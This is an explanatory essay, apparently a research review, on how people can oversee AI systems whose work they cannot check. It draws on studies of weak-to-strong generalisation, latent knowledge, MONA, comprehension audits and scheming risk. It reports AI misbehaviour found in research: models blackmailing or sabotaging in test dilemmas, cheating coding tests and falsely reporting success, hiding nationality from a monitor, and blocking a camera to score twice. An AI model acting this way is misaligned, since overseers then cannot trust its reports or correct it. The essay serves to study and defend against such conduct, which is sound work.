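Astra's score initially looked lower because Chandra and colleagues had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions to these problems. Once the specialists had corrected the errors, Astra's answer to each of these problems was right. After the final runs, the researchers also discovered that two problems didn't fully specify which conventions to use, so they allowed for more than one answer.

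Errors in the answer key distort the results most when the AI is very accurate. Suppose an AI is right on 980 of 1,000 problems, and the key is wrong on 4% of them, independently of the AI. The AI's 20 real mistakes will disagree with the key, but so will about 39 of its right answers. A perfect overseer would accept those 39 answers, so the test would count it as accepting 39 of 59 apparent mistakes, a wrong-acceptance rate of 66%.

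Rechecking every disagreement, as Chandra and colleagues did, corrects most of this. It misses mistakes that the AI and the key share, so a sample of the agreements needs rechecking too. Planting errors in sound work also gives a reliable key, since the tester knows what is wrong. But Recchia and colleagues warn that artificial errors may differ from those a deceptive model would make.

Questions of value may have no known answers to test an overseer against. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition the source of information about human values, however hard it is to get that information from them. A commenter on their post objected that people give different answers in different contexts and sometimes disagree with their own earlier answers on reflection. Both points seem right, so an answer key for such questions could only record what one group decided, and the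 same group might decide differently a month later.

Sandwiching also needs experts who are better than the model, and few people now outperform it on physics calculations like these. Researchers can still run the test with weaker models and less knowledgeable overseers, and measure how error rates change as the problems get harder. Extending that trend to problems no expert can solve would be a forecast, with no known answers to check it against.

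## Training from a weak overseer's judgements

The methods so far all try to make the overseer's judgements more accurate. Another approach is to train a more capable model on those judgements even though some will be wrong, and rely on it to learn what the overseer meant instead of copying the mistakes. If this works, the trained model could judge discoveries that the overseer can't.

A model that can write complicated code has probably already learned a good deal about whether code does what a user asked for. Burns and colleagues argue that the overseer only has to get the model to apply this knowledge, not teach it. They use the term *weak-to-strong generalisation* for cases where a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels does better than that supervisor.

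### The 2023 experiments

In their experiments, the small models that supplied the labels and the larger ones that learned from them all came from the GPT-4 family. The largest had taken about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. These were the results, as performance gap recovered (PGR):

| Task | Plain training on weak labels | With a simple improvement |
|---|---|---|
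| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Over 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often over 0.5 for the largest models | Rewarding confidence raised it from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the weakest supervisor and largest model |
| Best first move in chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, up to about 0.4 when the gap was small | Going through models of intermediate size helped, especially for the largest models |
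| Which chatbot answer people prefer | About 0.1, almost never over 0.2 | Training on the text of the answers first, without the preferences, added 0.1 to 0.2 |

The larger models almost always beat their supervisors. But the results were worst on judging which of two chatbot answers is better, the task most like an overseer's job. AI agents reached a PGR of 0.97 on a task of this kind in 2026, although a production trial of one of their methods showed no clear gain.

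The confidence method changes what training rewards. Let $f(x)$ be the large model's prediction for question $x$, $f_w(x)$ the small model's label, and $\hat{f}(x)$ the large model's own prediction turned into a firm yes or no. Training then minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), \hat{f}(x)\big)$$

where CE (cross-entropy) measures how far a prediction is from its target, and $\alpha$ sets how much the model's own opinion counts. The model can therefore disagree with a label at less cost. This helps only if the model's opinion tends to be better than the label. On some language tests, larger models did worse than smaller ones even after training on correct answers, and there the method could do harm.

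### Why a model may ignore its supervisor's mistakes

Suppose a supervisor gets 30% of yes-or-no labels wrong at random. A model trained on those labels can't predict which ones are wrong, so it does best by giving the right answer a 70% chance on every question. If it then always picks the likelier answer, it will be right every time. But if the supervisor gets the longest 30% of questions wrong, a model can learn that rule and repeat every mistake.

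Burns and colleagues tested both kinds of error and several others, keeping the share of wrong labels the same, and the results varied widely. In a simplified test, a model trained on randomly wrong labels became much more accurate than the labels, but a model that could easily reproduce the supervisor's mistakes hardly improved on the supervisor.

The mistakes of real small models were in between. Larger models copied fewer of them than smaller models did, even though larger models have more capacity to copy. Perhaps a small model's mistakes look random to a model that has never had to predict them.

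With enough training, the larger models started to copy their weak supervisor. On chatbot answers, accuracy often rose and then fell before the model had seen all its training data once. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 5 percentage points to PGR on that task and 15 on the language questions, but finding that moment requires knowing the correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) supports this with theory, concluding that the supervisor must already be fairly good and that the strong model should not train on the supervisor's labels for too long.

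The same work proves that, for some tasks and under certain assumptions,

$$\text{error}_{\text{strong}} \le \text{error}_{\text{weak}} - \text{disagreement}$$

where the last term measures how far the two models' outputs differ. This looks very useful, because an overseer can measure disagreement without knowing the right answers. However, a strong model that had learned something false would also disagree with its supervisor. The overseer would need to know that the assumptions hold before treating disagreement as a good sign.

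### Human mistakes may be easier to copy

Burns and colleagues list the ways their experiments differ from people supervising superhuman systems. Most importantly, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, because they will have learned from enormous amounts of human writing. The models in the experiments had no such practice at predicting the small models that supervised them, so the experiments may make weak-to-strong generalisation look easier than it will be.

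They tested an extreme case by adding a sentence to each question that stated the small model's verdict. The large model could then match the labels perfectly by repeating that verdict. PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002, and with the confidence method from around 0.8 to about 0.05. A person's mistakes won't be written into the question, but a model that can predict them accurately can match that person's labels in much the same way.

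Another difference is that the large models had probably read many correct answers to similar questions before the experiment. Superhuman knowledge won't be in human writing, so it may be harder to draw out. A small experiment with images gives some reassurance. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled pictures for DINO, a newer model that had learned from images without any labels. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time. DINO was right 64.2% of the time when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones, which gives a PGR of about 0.42.

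Burns and colleagues also never used their reward models to train another AI, so they don't know how well these would withstand reward hacking. Their plan assumes that a model fresh from its initial training has no long-term goals that would lead it to deceive its overseers.

### Criticism instead of labels

A weak overseer who can't tell whether an answer is right may still be able to criticise it usefully. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model answered a question, a weaker model criticised the answer, and the strong model revised it. The critic could, for example, suggest checking a special case, without having to solve the problem or find the exact error. Its criticism was meant to help the model that wrote the answer, rather than a judge as in debate.

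| Task | Strong model alone | After a weak critique |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 50.5% | 52.0% |
| Following precise instructions | 61.6% | 72.1% |
| Competition mathematics | 71.7% | 75.0% |

In mathematics, the gain was two problems out of 60, though the critic could solve only 40.0% of the problems itself.

Some of the improvement may come from having a second attempt. With 16 attempts at each instruction task, the strong model succeeded at least once on 77.8% of the tasks without critiques and 90.8% with them. Jin and colleagues then reused one critique for all 16 attempts, choosing, where possible, one that had turned a right answer into a wrong one. The model still succeeded on 88.0% of the tasks, so most of the gain didn't depend on good advice. On the science questions, however, reusing a harmful critique eliminated the gain. The model succeeded on 83.8% of the questions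 without critiques, 90.4% with them, 87.4% with one randomly chosen critique reused for all 16 attempts, and 83.3% with a harmful one reused.

Jin and colleagues also trained strong models to do without the critic:

1. The strong model writes eight answers to each question, and the weak model criticises each one.
2. The strong model revises its answers.
3. The researchers keep a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful.
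4. The strong model learns to write, without seeing the critique, as it would have written with it.

In the last step, training minimises

$$\sum_t \text{KL}\Big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\Big\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\Big)$$

where $\pi$ gives the model's probabilities for the next word or part of a word, $x$ is the question, $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far, and $f$ is the critique. The whole process then repeats with the improved model.

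Average accuracy on following instructions rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 science questions, accuracy rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six rounds, then fell to 39.3% by the tenth. As with debate training, an overseer without the answers wouldn't have known when to stop.

An overseer of superhuman work would also have trouble with the third step, because that step uses the correct answers to decide which critiques to keep. The results show that a stronger model can learn something from weak criticism, but the method can't yet pick out the good criticism when nobody knows the answer.

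### Eliciting latent knowledge

A model may have information that its output is bad even when the overseer sees nothing wrong with it. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named the problem of getting a model to report such information *eliciting latent knowledge*. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and a person watches through a camera. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera, the person will think the diamond is safe. The AI may have information that the diamond is gone, but its training could still lead it to answer "yes" when the person asks whether it is there.

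Suppose a person labels 1,000 such situations and gets 50 wrong because the camera was misleading. A model that always reports the information it has might match 950 of the labels. A model that predicts what the person would believe, which researchers call a *human simulator*, could match all 1,000. Training on the labels therefore favours the human simulator.

The person could throw out every situation they found hard to judge. Even if this removed all 50 mistakes, both models would match the remaining 950 labels, so the training data would not favour the honest one. The result of training would depend on which model was easier to learn.

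An AI might have worked out that a new battery design will fail after two years, while engineers see only excellent results from a six-month test. If past training rewarded the AI for agreeing with engineers' assessments, it may call the battery reliable. Asking it more questions wouldn't necessarily help, because an AI that has learned to give the answers people expect (a "human simulator") would answer those the same way.

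Chen and colleagues' agents reduced failures that public benchmarks can measure. The paper contrasts these failures with the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is hard to supervise because people's judgement is flawed on the cases that matter.

### Reading a model's internal activity

An overseer who can't rely on a model's answers might look for the information inside the model. A 2023 result suggests it may be there even when the model's answers are wrong. Burns and colleagues trained large models on weak labels, then used correct answers to fit a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the numbers inside the model that predicts the answer. The probe was right 78% of the time on average, noticeably more often than the models' own answers. A probe fitted to the models before this training was right 72% of the time.

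Training on flawed labels made the truth easier to read from the models with a probe, even though the models also learned some of the mistakes. But the researchers needed correct answers to fit the probe. A probe fitted to an overseer's labels might instead find the model's prediction of what the overseer believes.

A newer tool doesn't need labels. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. One turns the activity $h$ at some point in the original model into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct $h$ from the description alone. Training reduces the error

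$$\big\|\,h - \text{reconstruct}(\text{describe}(h))\,\big\|^2$$

so the description has to contain much of the information in $h$. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model had registered that it was being tested without saying so. The researchers confirmed their findings with other methods. They needed to, because training rewards the descriptions for allowing an accurate reconstruction, and nothing in it directly requires them to be true or clear to a person.

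Such tools are becoming more important because models' written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how they reach an answer. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards safety work that could produce benefits within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

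According to Lindsey, Anthropic now uses production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. If such a tool suggested that the model had registered a flaw in a discovery, an overseer would have good reason to investigate. Finding no such sign would be much weaker evidence that the discovery is sound, since the tool may have missed it or the model may not have noticed the flaw either.

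### Whether good behaviour carries over

Developers also need to know whether a model that behaves well in training will behave well elsewhere. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this with fictional dilemmas in which older Claude models could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests.

Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also gave good reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly tripling the amount of this data lowered it to about 1%. But the models trained on dilemmas like those in the test did not improve on separate audits of their behaviour.

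Training the model on less similar data, in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice, worked better. It also reduced misbehaviour to about 1%, but with one twenty-eighth as much data, and the model did better on a separate audit. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) and stories of AIs behaving well reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In tests on a smaller model, the benefits of training on constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

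This is good evidence that some training carries over from giving advice to taking action. We can learn less from it about weak overseers, because people can recognise blackmail as wrong, so the researchers could tell whether their training had worked. The quality of the examples also mattered a lot. The rate was 1% when Claude rewrote the advice to fit the constitution better, and 19% without that step. An overseer who couldn't recognise good advice might not have known that the rewriting was an improvement.

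Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training encouraged that, and they don't fully understand why the methods work. Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible. Some training carries over surprisingly well, but developers can't yet reliably predict which, so they have to test it.

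### What success on easier tasks supports

Overseers can test a model only on tasks they can check, and good results on those tasks can be misleading. Burns and colleagues trained models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles, with difficulty ratings up to a cut-off between 800 and 1,300. The models often improved on puzzles rated up to 1,500 or more. On puzzles rated 2,000 or above, they did about as well as without the training, or slightly worse. An overseer who could check only puzzles below 1,500 would have seen a clear improvement and might have expected it to continue on harder ones.

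The labels in that experiment were all correct, so a weak supervisor's mistakes did not cause the failure. But on language questions, large models trained only on easy examples often did well on harder ones. Whether success extends to harder problems evidently depends on the task.

A model could also behave differently where its overseer can't check. Jin and colleagues cite Yang and colleagues (2025), who found strong models that behaved as intended on questions their supervisor understood but not on others. Adding more questions that the supervisor understands would never reveal this.

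The most informative test questions are therefore those that the overseer would confidently get wrong but someone else can answer correctly. For example, researchers could train a model on laypeople's medical judgements, then test it on cases where most laypeople are mistaken and doctors have confirmed the diagnosis. If the model repeats the laypeople's mistakes, the overseer shouldn't trust it on harder cases. If it gives the doctors' answers, that is evidence that it has learned to do more than imitate its overseers, though the answers may have come from a medical textbook in its training data. A model's own discoveries won't be in any textbook, so an overseer who accepts one because the model passed such tests is still assuming that its answers reflect the information it has.

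## Judging research and strategies that cannot be tested in time

Suppose an AI gives a company a 200-page report concluding that the company's next model is safe to release. No experiment can settle this before the release, and nobody can write "safe" as a theorem for Lean to check. Overseers face the same problem when they judge a research agenda or a ten-year plan. Most writing about this problem concerns alignment research, because AI companies plan to automate it and may not get a second chance if the research is wrong.

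### Which research people can evaluate

*Can we safely automate alignment research?*, a 2025 essay by Joe Carlsmith, divides research by how people can evaluate it:

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Number-go-up | See whether a measurement improved | Making a model flatter its users less often |
| Normal science | Run experiments, test predictions, check the mathematics | Finding out how a model represents the truth internally |
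| Conceptual research | Think about it and argue | Choosing an overall strategy for making AI safe |

Chen and colleagues asked their agents to improve benchmark scores, so that work was number-go-up research. Research can take a lot of conceptual thinking and still not be conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense. He excludes Einstein's theory of relativity, for example, because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

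Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the alignment research that people can check by experiment or formal methods. Scientists have a good record of evaluating such work, and companies that want to automate biology or AI development will have to solve many of the same problems. The AI also needs only to match the best human researchers, whose work people already evaluate. Once it does, it could run huge numbers of experiments on debate, interpretability and other methods that would help people evaluate alignment research that can't be checked in these ways.

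Carlsmith worries more about conceptual research, because philosophers and people who forecast the distant future often disagree for a very long time. AI help may not be enough to judge research. Carlsmith doubts, for example, that a large team of untrained online workers could evaluate new string theory research, even if they split it into parts and listened to AIs debate it.

An overseer who can't judge an output can look at the process that produced it, just as someone who can't follow a string theory textbook can ask who wrote it and how. With an AI, that means studying its training, its internal activity and its behaviour on questions people can answer. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI that matches the best alignment researchers without major untestable conceptual advances. But combining the evidence into a case that this AI is safe would still be partly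 conceptual.

#### Objections from Wentworth and Byrnes

In the comments on the essay, Wentworth objects that ordinary science depends on conceptual work too. Wentworth had looked up how quickly the brain reabsorbs certain neurotransmitters and found two answers, about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. Repeating both experiments would produce both numbers again, so someone who trusted only experiments might conclude that the answer varies with the method. Wentworth thinks one experiment didn't measure reabsorption, and expects that some alignment experiments also fail to measure what researchers think they measure.

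Carlsmith replied that noticing such a mistake takes conceptual thinking, but that if an AI pointed it out, people could probably test whether the AI was right. Wentworth answered that this works only when the AI reports a problem, because nobody can verify a claim that a paper is missing nothing. Carlsmith thought the same difficulty would affect any attempt to get good ideas out of an AI, including ideas for more efficient models, and Wentworth roughly agreed.

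Their agreement is less reassuring for safety research than for other research. A developer who misses a more efficient design loses some money, but a company could release a dangerous model if its safety report misses a way the model can fail.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, thought Carlsmith should have talked simply about progress that is easy or hard to verify. In Byrnes's view of science, people with good judgement often work out the answer from hints, then gather increasingly direct evidence until everyone else has to accept it, as geologists did with plate tectonics. Philosophers can't settle questions this way, so bad ideas survive, and the people who hold them can rise in the field and hire others like themselves. Carlsmith agreed that ease of verification is what matters, but wanted to explain what makes progress easy to verify, and thinks experiments and formal methods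 are among the most important factors.

Byrnes also doubts that commercial pressure will solve the evaluation problem. An investor could give an AI $100,000 and promise to press a reward button if the account reaches $1 billion and a year of checks finds nothing wrong. The investor wouldn't need to understand any of the AI's decisions. Carlsmith's essay argues that results that take years to arrive are too slow and too scarce to train on. Byrnes replies that people reached the Moon without training on earlier Moon landings. If Byrnes is right, companies could automate much of the economy without learning to evaluate research that has no measurable result of this kind, and one of Carlsmith's reasons for optimism would be much weaker.

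### Mistakes that nobody intends

An AI could mislead its overseers without trying to. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, imagine a company that uses each generation of AI agents to help judge whether the next is *scheming*, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden aim. The research leads to an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that the new agent isn't scheming. They assume that the agents doing the research aren't scheming either, and argue as follows:

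1. Nobody can safely give a very capable agent the chance to do serious harm and see what it does. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal about the new agent.
2. This judgement is a *hard-to-supervise task*, one without clear criteria on which human judgement is systematically flawed. So is combining many results into one assessment.
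3. Agents that learn from human judgement will therefore make mistakes on these tasks, and people will tend to approve them.
4. The assessment can then look convincing and be badly wrong.
5. The company releases the new agent before anything exposes the mistake.

Routine work also involves such judgements. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, what situations to create and how to interpret an ambiguous response.

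Today's models already produce misleading work, especially on hard tasks. When a coding task was impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. People can catch many of these errors fairly easily. Bowkis and colleagues are worried about later ones, and give five reasons why AI errors may be harder to spot than human errors:

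- Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
- Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal to the model under examination that it is taking a test.
- Agents with the same weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes.
- Agents can produce far more research than people, which makes it harder to see how the pieces depend on each other.
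- Some solutions may rely on concepts or arguments that people can't follow at all.

The concern about shared mistakes has the most direct evidence, since AI judges already tend to make the same mistakes. The concern about arguments nobody can follow is still mostly a prediction for alignment research, though the example of the unread proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes it easy to imagine.

### Ten correct papers and a false conclusion

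An overall assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it is right. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new agent is scheming. Ten papers each describe a different test, which a safe agent always passes and a scheming agent passes 55% of the time. The new agent passes all ten. If the tests are independent, a scheming agent would do this with probability $0.55^{10}$, or about 0.25%, so the chance that the agent is scheming falls to

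$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.0025}{0.2 \times 0.0025 + 0.8} \approx 0.06\%$$

Now suppose all ten tests rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong. If it is right, a scheming agent passes each test half the time. If it is wrong, a scheming agent passes every test. Each paper's figure of 55% is still correct, because $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.55$. But a scheming agent now passes all ten tests with probability $0.9 \times 0.5^{10} + 0.1$, or about 10.1%, so the chance that the agent is scheming is

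$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.101}{0.2 \times 0.101 + 0.8} \approx 2.5\%$$

This is about 40 times the first figure. Ninety more papers based on the same theory would lower it only to 2.4%, while one equally strong test that didn't rely on the theory would lower it to 1.4%. An overseer in this position should ask for evidence that doesn't rely on the theory.

In real cases, nobody may have noticed that the papers share a theory. Papers can also become linked suddenly. If a new agent learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that had assumed this was impossible would fail together. Analysts made a similar mistake before the 2008 financial crisis, when they priced bundles of mortgages using correlations from a period in which house prices had only risen.

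One response is to have an AI choose a few key papers, which makes the links easier to trace, but the overseer then has to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest borrowing methods from safety engineering that map how pieces of evidence depend on each other. They think existing debate and amplification protocols don't deal well with this problem, because these protocols assume that the answers to the parts are easy to combine.

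### Whether science would correct the mistake

Scientists have recovered from many shared mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether. They gave up this idea because of Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 special theory of relativity. Bowkis and colleagues accept that repeated testing usually corrects errors in fields like physics, though less reliably in fields like psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test.

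Physicists believed in the aether for too long without harming anyone, but a mistake about aligning superintelligence could be catastrophic. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Charlie Griffin of the UK's AI Security Institute discusses tasks that are "unsafe to verify". Developers of a trading AI can test it first with pretend money, then with real money, and finally by letting it run a company. Each stage gives more direct evidence but carries more risk. Alignment researchers may have no such sequence for superintelligence, because they can't release a misaligned one and correct it after a catastrophe.

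Science corrects itself partly because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise each other. A reader of Jan Leike's essay *Alignment is not solved* (2026) points out that this protection would weaken if one model, or a few closely related ones, did most of a field's research.

A commenter on the paper by Bowkis and colleagues expects a milder outcome, mainly a loss of productivity. In the commenter's view, people will know that some AI research is bad and give all of it less weight, so millions of AI papers might persuade them no more than thousands of human ones. This seems plausible, but giving each paper less weight doesn't solve the problem of correlation. In the example above, suppose a cautious overseer assumes that a scheming agent would pass each test 80% of the time instead of 55%. After ten papers, the overseer's estimate is 2.6%, which happens to be about right. After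 50 papers, it is 0.0004%, when the correct figure is still 2.4%.

#### Leike's more hopeful view

Leike argues that people need an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it well, and that they don't have to align superintelligence directly. Researchers could read and understand this AI's work because it would be at a human level and in their own field. Researchers can already measure progress in several areas, for example with PGR or with AI auditors that try to provoke bad behaviour. Where good research taste is hard to automate, models could try many ideas, filter the findings and replicate the most interesting ones many times.

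Leike also admits that Anthropic spent a good part of 2025 on scalable oversight for hard tasks without clear criteria, made little progress and doesn't really know why.

Replication would catch many results that were due to chance. It wouldn't catch a false assumption that the same model made every time, as with the ten papers. Leike's plan also depends on AI research remaining understandable to people for long enough to be useful. That period may be short, judging by the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

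### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Strategies are harder to judge than single outputs, because an early step can change the evidence about later ones. An AI running a business might improve sales, or it might first change how the business records them. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", a training method from Google DeepMind that is meant to prevent this without requiring the overseer to detect it.

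Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an AI to choose the action $a$ that brings the most reward now and later. In a situation $s$, it maximises

$$r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[\text{all later rewards}]$$

MONA replaces the later rewards with the overseer's own forecast:

$$r(s,a) + r^{A}(s,a)$$

where $r^{A}$ is how useful the overseer expects the action to be in future. The overseer gives this approval without seeing what the action leads to.

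Suppose an AI can either cut prices or do something strange. Cutting prices brings a reward of 1 now and 3 later, as the overseer correctly predicts. The strange action brings −1 now and 10 later, but the overseer sees no use in it and predicts 0 later. Ordinary training counts the actual later reward, so it favours the strange action by 9 to 4. MONA counts the overseer's prediction instead, so it favours cutting prices by 4 to −1. This prevents a fraud if the 10 would have come from falsified sales records, but it also blocks the strange action if the 10 would have come from a brilliant new idea.

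#### Three experiments

In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to solve it. It received rewards for writing correct tests and for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct tests that were easy to pass, such as ones that all had the same answer. It earned high rewards, but its programs did badly on tests that the researchers had kept back. With MONA, it earned lower rewards but wrote better programs.

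In the second experiment, the model had to rewrite each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time.

With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its descriptions. It described one Welsh applicant's finances favourably, but when the researchers changed only the nationality to English, its description emphasised how little money the applicant had left after expenses. The monitor did not detect this. When trained with MONA, the model made decisions that didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as it could without that information.

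The third experiment used a simple grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera and score twice, but MONA prevented this. The overseer's forecasts didn't have to be perfect. Even after adding a lot of noise to them, the researchers could find a setting that let the agent look a few steps ahead and do the task well without cheating.

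The method depends on keeping results out of the approval. In another version of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model made a decision from each rewritten application, and the researchers used the result as the approval. The model began hiding nationality in its tone again. For the same reason, an overseer can't safely hand the forecasting to anyone who predicts rewards well. Traders in a prediction market, for example, might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward and so encourage the model to keep hiding it.

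*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed the grid result from the original team's published data, in which ordinary training led to cheating 91.5% of the time and MONA led to none. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with a model trained to predict good and bad behaviour. The best version never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the original. It was trained for only 1,536 steps, while the original was trained for about a million, so this is weak evidence about how well learned approval could eventually work.

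#### What MONA gives up

Farquhar and colleagues say that Move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because the move's value surprised experts. An AI trained with MONA can still outperform its overseer, since people often recognise a good plan they couldn't have thought of. The AI could also explain each action before the overseer approves it, although this gives it more opportunity to win approval by being persuasive rather than right.

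MONA doesn't help if a single step is enough to fool the overseer, as when a chatbot flatters a user. Each step therefore has to be small enough to judge accurately, but a very capable system may be able to do serious harm even in one small step. Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025, and recommended it mainly for cases where people can't trust either the final result or their own ability to detect cheating. In those cases it seems right to give up some brilliant plans, because an overseer who can't tell them from harmful ones has no safe way to use them.

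### Checking that people understand the research

MONA and Leike's plan both rely on people paying attention to what the AI is doing. Bodkin and colleagues give reasons to doubt that they will. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also studied code reviews in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and June 2026, human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate on code with signs of AI use, and to 46% on other code. Meanwhile, the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code. Reviewers may have been paying as much attention as before, but spreading it over far more code.

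Their proposed remedy, published in October 2026, is the *comprehension audit*, which tests whether the people responsible for AI-produced research understand it. It works much like a thesis defence:

1. Independent auditors pick a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model trains, and study its code and records.
2. They call in the people responsible at short notice, so that nobody has time to cram.
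3. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, those people explain the work. They may use AI to find and display things, but not to answer questions.
4. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure.

At least one person must be able to explain each important aspect of the work. The auditors expect a thorough understanding of the design, the code and the research process, and a good knowledge of the results. They don't expect anyone to explain a model's inner workings better than the field can. After a failure, the company has to pause any release that depends on the work until someone understands it. A team that fails repeatedly could lose its permission to release anything.

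A company wouldn't need to audit everything. If people fail to understand a share $f$ of the work, the chance that $n$ random audits find at least one failure is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

With $f = 25\%$, 17 audits find one 99% of the time. With $f = 5\%$, it takes 90.

No laboratory has yet tried comprehension audits, and the grading standards are untested. Auditors who depend on a company for money or access might hesitate to fail it, and competition could lead companies to weaken the rules.

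Even a well-run audit can show only that people understand the work, not that the work is correct. Researchers who had written the ten papers on scheming could easily pass one and still believe the false theory. Work can also be correct when nobody understands it. Alpöge would probably have failed an audit on his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but this hardly mattered because the kernel had checked the proof. Audits would be more useful for a safety assessment, where nothing else checks the reasoning and someone who understands it at least has a chance of finding a mistake.

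### Deciding without a check

When an overseer has to decide without a reliable check, how sure they need to be depends on what a mistake would cost. Let $p$ be the probability that an output is a genuine improvement, $B$ the benefit if it is, and $L$ the harm if it isn't. Accepting it is better than declining it when

$$p > \frac{L}{B+L}$$

An overseer needs to be 50% sure that a proposal will help if the possible harm equals the possible benefit, and 99% sure if the harm would be 99 times the benefit.

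In the example of the ten papers, the correct estimate of a 2.5% chance of scheming justifies a release only if the harm would be less than about 40 times the benefit. The mistaken estimate of 0.06% would seem to justify it even if the harm were 1,500 times the benefit. An overseer who isn't sure whether the evidence is correlated should therefore estimate the risk under both assumptions, and look for another option if the two estimates lead to different decisions.

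#### Waiting

Waiting makes most sense when useful evidence is expected and the opportunity to act will still exist when it arrives. For example, an AI's research agenda may predict the results of experiments that someone already plans to run. The overseer should write down beforehand which results would count for or against the agenda, and when to decide. Without such a plan, an overseer who waits may in effect be rejecting the output without acknowledging it.

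Delay can be harmful if a competitor moves ahead or people suffer in the meantime. It also has little benefit when the only new evidence will be more arguments from the same AI.

#### Trying it on a small scale

A city that receives an AI's plan for its buses can try it on two routes for a month and then go back to the old timetable. This is often the best choice, because people can measure the plan's effects instead of arguing about them. Such a trial works only if it is reversible and the effects that matter show up at a small scale. A timetable might work well on two routes but cause chaos at the central station when every route adopts it.

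Trials are least convincing as evidence that very capable systems are safe. A test on a weaker model may reveal little about a stronger one, and an AI could behave well only until the trial is over in order to gain approval.

#### Accepting on track record

As Goldman advises about experts, an AI's track record is most useful when it comes from similar questions whose answers later became clear. An overseer can build such a record by writing down all the AI's recommendations, including any that nobody follows, before anyone knows how they will turn out.

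A good record can justify accepting many small recommendations, since an occasional failure does little damage, but it is much weaker support for accepting a single large one. An AI that has been right 100 times in a row could still be wrong 3% of the time, and its record may be no evidence of how it will do on a new kind of problem.

#### Declining

The case for declining an AI's proposal is strongest when a mistake would be irreversible, no useful evidence is coming, and the AI has no relevant record. The overseer will sometimes turn down an excellent idea. Declining can also be risky, because the existing arrangement may be causing harm. A hospital with no effective treatment for a disease has more reason to try a strange proposal than one whose patients usually recover.

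An overseer who declines a proposal can ask the AI for another way to reach the same aim, in steps that people can check or reverse. It also makes sense to keep the proposal and reconsider it when better evidence or methods become available. If the overseer turned it down only because nobody could judge it, the developers should leave that decision out of the training data, so that the AI doesn't learn to stop proposing such ideas.
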